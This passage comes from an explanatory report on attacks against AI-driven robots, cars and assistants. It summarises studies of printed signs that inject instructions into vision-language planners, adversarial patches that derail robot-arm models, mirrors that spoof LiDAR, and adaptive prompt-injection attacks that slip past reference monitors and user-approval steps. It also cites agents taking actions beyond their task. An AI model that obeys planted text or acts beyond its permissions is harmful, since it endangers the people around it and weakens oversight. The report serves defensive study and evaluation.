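Ling and colleagues also tested six of the models on a real wheeled robot with cameras, where attacks succeeded 80% to 98% of the time. These rates are higher than those for CHAI's small car, but the standard for success was looser. Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's reply contained the attacker's chosen word, so a reply that mentioned the word while rejecting the order would count. In CHAI, an attack succeeded only if the model chose one particular wrong command.

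The attack worked much less often from further away or from the side. On the real robot, the message worked against GPT-4o 93% of the time from one metre, 70% from four metres and 36% from five. When the camera saw the message from 60 degrees to the side, success fell to between 3% and 31%, depending on the model, although the team calls the attack highly robust to changes of viewpoint.

A slow robot that drives towards a paper bag will eventually see the message on it clearly. A car on a normal road would pass too quickly, so the message would have to be legible from much farther away. It would have to be 25 times as wide to look as large at 50 metres as it does on the bag at two metres.

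Unlike Burbano's team, Ling and colleagues measured how well some defences worked. The most effective defence was to hide all text in the picture before the model received it, but this also hid useful signs. Hiding only suspicious keywords, or telling the model to ignore harmful text, preserved more of the robot's abilities but stopped fewer attacks.

### Whether newer models resist better

The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence on later ones is mixed. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (August 2026) tested signs against models that planned how a robot arm should sort objects. In 5,670 trials with 20 different messages, the signs succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. Gemini 2.5 Flash is newer than GPT-4o but was no less vulnerable. The low rate for Qwen3-VL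 is encouraging, but it comes from only one model.

The GPT-4o results also show why models can't be ranked by rates from different studies. The model followed signs in 27% of these trials but in 71% to 91% of CHAI's tests on new pictures, after CHAI had searched for the best sign for each task.

*Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, in scenarios involving wearable devices such as smart glasses. Models with stronger reasoning were not necessarily more resistant, and messages worked better when they suited the scene. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Gemini 4 Argon resisted instructions hidden in text much better than earlier Gemini models did. That is some reason to expect progress with signs too, but confirming it would require a separate test.

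Simple defences may help more than using a newer model. The robot-arm study tested warning the model in its prompt, checking its plan in a second step and masking text in the picture. All three substantially reduced the risk, though each had drawbacks.

### Models that output movements

A vision-language-action model, or VLA model, goes one step further and produces the robot's movements itself. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write it as

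a_t = f(x_t, l)

where x_t is the camera image at step t, l is the instruction and a_t is the next action. For a robot arm, an action is typically seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to rotate it and one to open or close the gripper. The arm carries out the action, the camera takes a new picture and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times in one task. Some models, such as OpenVLA, generate each number as a token, much as a language model generates a word. Others, such as π₀, generate a smooth sequence of movements.

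An attacker can disturb this cycle with a patch, a printed square with no message for the model to read. The patch changes the picture's embedding and therefore the seven numbers. As with road signs, the software that designs the patch can allow for different views and lighting.

Meaningless patterns were poor attacks in CHAI's comparison, where a model reasoned in words before choosing one of two roofs. A VLA model may be more vulnerable to them because small errors in movement can add up. If a patch pushes the hand two millimetres to one side at every step and the model does not correct for it, the hand is ten centimetres off after 50 steps. But the robot can recover because each new picture shows where its hand is, so a successful patch has to keep disturbing the robot's movements.

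Researchers mostly test attacks on robots with LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting soup in a basket. They usually define attack success as the share of tasks that fail. This overstates the effect of the attack, since robots also fail some tasks without one, and a harmless picture can cause failures too.

### A patch designed from the first few frames

Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker could record the whole task before designing the patch. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues showed that recording only the first frames can be enough. The attacker uses those frames to design one patch and leaves it in place for the rest of the task.

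The attacker also needs information from inside the model, in particular its attention maps, which show how strongly each word of the instruction is linked to each part of the picture. The software places the patch where attention is strongest. It then adjusts the pattern to move the model's attention away from the objects in the instruction, such as the soup or the basket, and to push the hand towards a sharply curved path, which is harder to control than a smooth one.

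The attack made OpenVLA fail 81% of its tasks on average with the first 30 frames, and 59% with only ten. In a separate study of the same benchmark, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks without any patch, so the attack caused most but not all of the failures. Compressing or blurring the camera image first barely helped, leaving failure rates of 79% and 80%.

The team then printed an 18-centimetre patch and placed it in front of a real robot arm. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition. Drops this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the team reports no comparison with an ordinary picture of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the pattern rather than from having an unfamiliar object in view.

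### A patch that chooses the action

An attack that controls what a robot does could be more dangerous than one that only makes it fail. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, August 2026) presents DURA, an attack that tries to make the robot repeat one chosen action, such as staying still or moving forward. DURA uses an image generator to keep the patch looking like a normal picture instead of coloured noise.

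DURA has a white-box version and a black-box version. In the black-box version, the attacker submits pictures and instructions to the model and sees only the actions it outputs. The software tries many slightly different patches and moves towards those that bring the model's action closer to the one the attacker wants. By default it uses about 205,000 queries per patch, which would take 57 hours at one query a second. The attack is therefore practical for someone who has a copy of the robot's software, but not for someone watching a robot across a room.

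Han and colleagues report attack success rates of 79.3% to 100%, but these count every failed task, whether or not the robot did what the attacker wanted. Even an ordinary picture in the patch's place raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. The share of steps in which OpenVLA performed the attacker's chosen action is more informative. It rose from 25% without a patch to 67% with the black-box patch and 82% with the white-box patch. This is good evidence that the attacker can influence, though not fully control, what the robot does.

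The printed patch made a real Franka arm stop while it was putting bread in a basket. The arm resumed when the researchers removed the patch, and stopped again when they put it back. They do not give a success rate for the real arm, so the test shows that the effect is repeatable but not how reliable it is.

### One patch for several models

Both of those attacks need some access to the model that controls the robot. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (November 2026) designed a patch on one model, FastWAM, and used it unchanged against four others. FastWAM is a "world action model", a type that also learns to predict how a scene will change.

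The search looks for a patch that changes the network's internal numbers as much as possible just before it outputs an action, rather than one that causes a particular wrong movement. One version measures the change as one minus the cosine similarity between the numbers with and without the patch. Face matchers also use cosine similarity. Liu and colleagues expected this approach to carry over to other tasks and models better than a patch tied to one specific movement.

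The table shows how many simulated tasks each model completed with that version of the patch. Each percentage comes from 400 trials.

| Model | No patch | Random pattern | Designed patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FastWAM (used for the design) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50% |
| π₀ | 93% | 76.25% | 26% |

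The comparison with a random pattern makes these results more convincing than most. The random pattern reduced success by only 7 to 17 percentage points on the four models the attacker had no access to, while the designed patch reduced it by 46 to 67. FastWAM itself was easily disrupted even by the random pattern, which caused more than half as large a drop as the designed patch.

The patch's effect also depended on its position. The researchers put it under the object the robot was supposed to handle. When they moved it elsewhere on the table, the models completed between 50% and 91% of tasks.

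An attacker can also use the patch's position to choose which object the robot mishandles. The team tested six two-object tasks with the patch under the second object. The robots completed only 2% to 3% of the tasks, but in 87% to 90% of the failures they had handled the first object correctly. The team also reports that printed patches disrupted a real robot.

| | Partially observable patch (June) | DURA (August) | Object-associated patch (November) |
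| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the attacker needs | Attention maps and the first frames of the task | Full access, or about 205,000 queries | Full access to a different model |
| Aim | Failure | A chosen action | Failure with a chosen object |
| Transfer between models | Not tested; the team attacked OpenVLA and Hume separately | Between versions of OpenVLA; π₀-FAST attacked separately | From one model to four others |
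| Real robot | Success fell from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8% | Arm stopped and resumed repeatedly, without a success rate | Tasks disrupted, without a rate in the main paper |

An attacker who could combine the strengths of these attacks would be more dangerous, but none of the studies combined them. The patch that transfers best does not let the attacker choose the robot's movement, and the one that does needs extensive access. The best measurements on a real arm come from an attack that requires the model's attention maps.

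### Driving models in simulation

Researchers are beginning to test driving models in the same way. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compared camera-only systems in a simulator. Some patches were meant to hide pedestrians at a crossing, and others to alter the steering on a motorway.

*ReasonBreak* (2026) corrupted the text given to driving models that write out their reasoning. In simulation, this made cars collide, leave the road or end up in the wrong lane. Alpamayo 1.5, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, was relatively robust. In some runs, the corrupted text prevented one accident and caused another. A test on recorded video can't show such effects, because the recording doesn't change when the model chooses a different path.

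*Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) examines an attack that alters a car's camera image to change the car's path while keeping the model's written reasoning the same. Engineers who rely on that reasoning to detect attacks might therefore miss this one. The attack is white-box, meaning it requires access to the model's internals, and it changes the digital image directly, so a person could not carry it out from the roadside.

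### Commercial vehicles and robots

Several companies have said that their products use such models. In 2024, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto began installing a vision-language model in customers' cars, where its output helped guide a faster network that did most of the driving. The company moved to a vision-language-action (VLA) model in 2025. Waymo said in December 2025 that its driving system includes a vision-language model for rare situations, such as a burning vehicle on the road. The US company Figure controls its humanoid robots with its own VLA model, Helix.

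In October 2026, *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain’t Waymo* (Walford, 2026) reported that three researchers had general-purpose chatbots drive a rented Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park. The car moved in short lurches. Response time is an obstacle, since a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres in the second a model might take to respond. Ling and colleagues write that such delays currently keep large vision-language models out of safety-critical control, and that developers mostly use them as assistants to other driving software.

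The published attacks do not show how these products would respond. CHAI tested general models not trained specifically for driving or flying, and the patch studies used open research models. A company's model has different parameters and training data, and may combine camera images with LiDAR or radar data. The companies also say little about how much control the model has. If it only advises the main driving network, a sign that changes its output may have no effect when that network produces a different decision.

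A separate safety controller can also block a dangerous command. Suppose a sign makes the model order a car forward in 82% of cases, and a separate emergency brake misses the pedestrian in 2% of cases. If the two failures are unrelated, about 1.6% of attempts end in a collision. Burbano's robotic car could either stop or hit an obstacle, and such a brake is designed to prevent that kind of collision.

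A safety controller prevents only what its designers defined as dangerous. A drone that follows the wrong car can still fly safely. A robot arm that stays still because of an adversarial patch breaks no limit on speed or force, and when a delivery robot obeys a sign telling it to stop, it does what most safety systems do as a default response to uncertainty. Attacks that waste a machine's time or send it to the wrong place may therefore be more likely to work on real products than attacks that cause a crash.

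There appears to be no confirmed public case of someone using a written sign or a calculated patch to take control of a commercial vehicle or robot.

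## Cross-checking sensors and limiting what a deceived system can do

A lock, a car or an assistant has to do something even when what it perceives may be false. Its designers can add a second check, so that an attacker has to defeat both checks. They can also limit what the system can do once it has been deceived.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose a door opens only if a face check and a voice check both accept the visitor. Each check wrongly accepts 5% of impostors and wrongly rejects 2% of residents. If the errors are independent, an impostor passes both checks with probability

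0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

A resident fails at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0396, or about 4%

The second check cuts false acceptances to a twentieth of their former level and nearly doubles false rejections.

The gain depends on independence. In general,

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did)

If every attack that fools the first check also fools the second, false acceptances stay at 5%. If half of them do, false acceptances fall to 2.5%, which is still ten times the 0.25% expected if the two checks failed independently. The Ghost Attack could fool both checks because a single pane of glass alters the picture that both the face matcher and the morph detector receive. Two programs that analyse the same picture usually add less protection than two sensors that measure different things.

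A car's designers also have to decide whether the car should brake when either sensor reports an obstacle or only when both do. If either is enough, an attacker can create a false obstacle by fooling one sensor but has to fool both to hide a real one. Requiring both makes false obstacles harder to create, but an attacker can then hide a real one by fooling just one sensor.

### How fusion software weighs its sensors

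Fusion software usually combines measurements instead of applying such a strict rule. A textbook method weights each measurement by one divided by the square of its typical error. If a LiDAR is typically wrong by 0.1 metres and a camera by 1 metre, their weights are 100 and 1. When the LiDAR puts an obstacle at 20 metres and the camera puts it at 40, the combined estimate is

(100 × 20 + 1 × 40) / 101 = 20.2 metres

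Letting LiDAR dominate sensor fusion is sensible in ordinary driving, but if an attacker has moved the LiDAR points, the camera can do little to correct the error. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list this dominance as a condition for many LiDAR attacks to affect what the car does.

Neural networks learn how much to rely on each sensor, so they can come to depend on one without anyone choosing this. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five programs on recorded drives and corrupted one sensor at a time. Strong vertical blur in the camera image lowered the detection score of one program, CRN, by 25%, while deleting 70% of the radar points lowered it by 3%. In a program that estimates distances, even the mildest vertical blur made the average error 3.5 times as large, while severe errors in the radar's distances raised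 it by only 13%.

The object detectors tend to find candidate objects in the camera image first and then keep only the radar points that fit them, so they discard most false radar points. For the same reason, a working radar can't make up for a blurred camera. Zhou and colleagues propose estimating each sensor's reliability separately and giving less weight to a damaged one, but they did not test this. Their radar attacks were fairly crude, and an attack designed for a particular program might do more harm.

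### A mirror that makes sensors disagree

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used about 60 dollars' worth of mirrors to add false objects to a LiDAR's view and remove real ones. A laser pulse that hits a mirror can bounce to a wall and return the same way. The sensor assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line, so it reports

distance = sensor to mirror + mirror to wall

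If a mirror is 5 metres from the LiDAR sensor and a wall is 4 metres from the mirror, the sensor records a surface 9 metres away in the direction of the mirror, where there may be nothing. A mirror can also deflect pulses towards the ground, so the sensor records open road instead of the obstacle behind the mirror. Random pulse timing and fingerprinting don't help, because the returning pulses are the car's own.

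In the team's tests, a traffic cone four metres in front of a stationary car vanished from the LiDAR data at every mirror angle. The driving software Autoware also identified a mirror's false points as a vehicle, with up to 74% confidence, in separate tests. When Autoware drove the car at 8 kilometres an hour, the car stopped for this phantom. Depending on the mirror's angle, it stopped well before a turn or braked sharply midway through it. The paper gives no success rate for these drives. In simulation, a car braked from over 25 kilometres an hour and the car behind ran into it. The team did not let a self-driving car approach a hidden cone, so the tests don't show that a mirror can make a car hit an object hidden from its LiDAR. The physical tests took place in a closed car park and on an adjacent campus road, and nobody is publicly known to have used a mirror this way in traffic.

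A camera could reveal the deception, but the car's software would still have to decide which sensor to trust. The table shows why comparing the two sensors' reports isn't enough to make that decision.

| What is really there | LiDAR reports | Camera reports | Better response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A mirror phantom | Obstacle | Clear road | Keep going |
| A pedestrian on a dark road | Obstacle | Clear road | Stop |
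| A cone hidden by a mirror | Clear road | Obstacle | Stop |
| A picture projected onto the road | Clear road | Obstacle | Keep going |

The first two cases produce the same reports but need opposite responses, and so do the last two. Always trusting the LiDAR fails in the first and third cases, and always trusting the camera fails in the second and fourth. The mirror may also mislead the camera, since it reflects visible light.

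A third sensor can help if it measures something the other two don't. Yahia and colleagues added a thermal camera, which showed the mirror as a cool rectangle on warm asphalt and no heat where the LiDAR reported a vehicle. They give no error rates. A car that has been parked overnight may be no warmer than the road, so a lack of heat doesn't prove the road is clear. Hot weather and dirt on the lens also make the thermal image less useful.

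### When stopping is what the attacker wants

In all four cases, a car that stops whenever its sensors disagree avoids hitting anything. But an attacker can then block a road just by making the sensors disagree, and a mirror is enough to do that. An unnecessary stop can also cause a rear-end collision.

Such a rule would cause false alarms even without an attacker. Suppose the software compares the sensors ten times a second and wrongly finds a conflict once in a million comparisons. At 36,000 comparisons an hour, a car would stop for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have about 360 such stops daily.

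Slowing down until the sensors agree is usually a better response, and Yahia and colleagues suggest it as one option. An attacker could still delay the car but would find it harder to strand it in a junction. This doesn't prevent every blockage, though. The man who trapped Waymo taxis in Denver used real traffic cones, which the cars recognised correctly.

### What time and physics add

Comparing sensors does not help if an attacker deceives both in the same way. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching false objects into the camera images and LiDAR data of 400 recorded scenes. The software detected 88% of the false cars and 83% of the false pedestrians. This was a simulation, and a real attacker would have to aim two devices at the same apparent spot within about a tenth of a second. The detector, PointPillars, was originally designed for LiDAR alone, so the false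 LiDAR points may have caused most of these detections.

Software can also check whether an object behaves plausibly over time. An obstacle that moves 5 metres between two LiDAR scans a tenth of a second apart would be travelling at 180 kilometres an hour. A parked car that first appears 8 metres ahead on an open road is suspicious because the sensors should have detected it earlier. The inertial check described earlier applies the same principle to a vehicle's own position.

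A system can also check whether a detected object is physically plausible. A solid object blocks the laser pulses that would have hit the road behind it, so points with road visible behind them are suspect. A phantom object created by a mirror can pass this test because the mirror blocks those pulses too. It can also persist from scan to scan and move smoothly as the car approaches, as a real object would.

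If the software needs half a second of consistent scans before it accepts an obstacle, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels another 7 metres. Engineers can shorten the wait for nearby objects, but the software is then more likely to accept a false object at close range.

### What certified robustness guarantees

A certified defence can cover small changes anywhere in a picture, as well as the patches on road signs described earlier. For a model f, an input x and a distance r, it guarantees that

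f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ no larger than r

The two-pixel classifier from the beginning of the report illustrates this. Its score was 2x₁ − 3x₂, and the stranger's image scored −0.20. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the score can rise by at most 2ε + 3ε = 5ε. No attack with ε below 0.04 can therefore raise the score to zero, and the successful attack used an ε of 0.05.

Deep networks are too complicated for such a simple calculation. In a common method called randomised smoothing, software adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If a share p of the copies gets that answer, the guaranteed distance is

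r = σ · z(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, r is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Because the software estimates p from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A sticker that changes 1,000 pixels by 0.5 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a distance of √(1,000 × 0.25) = 15.8, almost 50 times the guaranteed limit. Physical attacks often exceed the limit because they make large changes to a small area. Certificates designed for patches handle these attacks better but, as with traffic signs, can still leave many images without a guarantee.

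Many attacks, such as a photograph of the resident or a written sign that tells a robot to proceed, are new inputs rather than small changes to an existing one. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer changes, so if the original answer was wrong, it will stay wrong. Smoothing also takes time. If a network needs 10 milliseconds per picture, 1,000 noisy copies take 10 seconds unless the hardware can process many at once.

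### Testing against attackers who know the defence

Most defences have no such guarantee, so developers rely on tests, which can mislead if the attacks don't adapt to the defence. One of the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model focused on it. Fixed attacks succeeded against this defence as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive ones succeeded more than 95%. One successful attack presented the malicious action as a necessary step before the user's request, so repeating the request didn't help.

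The gap isn't always so large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for a small open model. The average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an adaptive attacker that tried to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user received it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works best when developers know exactly what must not get out, because one that searches for a particular password can't recognise every sensitive fact in someone's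 email.

### Giving a system fewer permissions

Ordinary code can restrict actions as well as replies. Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system has only the permissions its task requires. A program called a reference monitor checks every action against a set of rules before the action takes effect. For example, after an assistant reads a stranger's email, the rules might let it draft a reply but not unlock a door.

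In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor called Progent with a small open model. Progent reduced the average success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. The team then disguised the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step, hoping Progent would loosen its rules. This adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

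That is encouraging but weak evidence. The team used only one handwritten template, and the disguise may have made the attack less persuasive to the assistant. The researchers also work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools of this kind. With Progent, the assistant completed 27.1% of its ordinary tasks under attack, compared with 45.2% without it, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

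### Asking the user first

Before a risky action, the system can ask its owner for approval. The request should come through a separate channel that the attacker can't influence, such as a phone app that shows exactly what the device will do. Google's confirmation step failed when a user's "yes" to a harmless question also approved opening a window.

Even an accurate request may not contain enough information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an assistant to send only summary totals to an auditor. The assistant later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the name looks harmless, but the file contains the full invoices. The researchers showed 80 volunteers requests like this, half of which were unsafe, in one of four formats.

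| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People clearly made better decisions when they had more information. They did better when told the consequence than when shown a log, but that difference could be due to chance. The best format took about 17 seconds longer per request than the short description, which adds up to more than five minutes a day for someone who receives 20 requests. People may also pay less attention at home, where unsafe requests are much rarer than in the study.

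Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted actions. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received about 11 requests instead of 18 but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions.

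The participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Those who saw every request approved 40%. Not all of these actions were harmful, since one was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, so the assignment was not fully random. Still, the result is a reason to choose "never" for anything the assistant shouldn't do.

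Confirmation also fails outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and users' files, and found that human review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, an action went through under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

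### Safe defaults and independent controllers

A mistaken approval matters less if the owner can reverse the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people cared whether they could undo an action, and that fatigue affected how closely they watched the assistant. An assistant could therefore switch on a lamp without asking, keep deleted files for a month, and ask for approval only before making payments or opening doors. Fewer requests would also leave people more time to read the important ones.

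A front door can stay locked from the outside by default and still open by hand from the inside, which is fairly safe. A moving car has no equivalent default, because stopping in a motorway lane can be as dangerous as continuing, so it may have to slow down and find a safe place to stop.

An independent safety controller, such as a separate emergency brake, needs its own sensors. If it uses the same LiDAR as the main system, it will stop for the same phantom obstacle created by a mirror. Autoware's braking software did this even though it was working as designed.

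### People whom the checks reject

Extra checks also shut out genuine users. In a building where residents come in 1,000 times a day, the 4% rejection rate from the first example means 40 refusals. A second try would leave only one or two people outside if errors were independent, but the same people tend to fail repeatedly. Perhaps an injury has changed their face, or they can't make the movement a liveness test requires, so a system with an average rejection rate of 4% can still refuse someone every time.

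Such people need a way in that doesn't use their face or voice, like a key, a card or a PIN, but this also gives an attacker another option. Five guesses at a random four-digit PIN succeed 0.05% of the time, which would raise the overall false acceptance rate from 0.25% with the two independent checks alone to about 0.30%. With unlimited guesses, an attacker would always get in eventually, however good the other two checks were.
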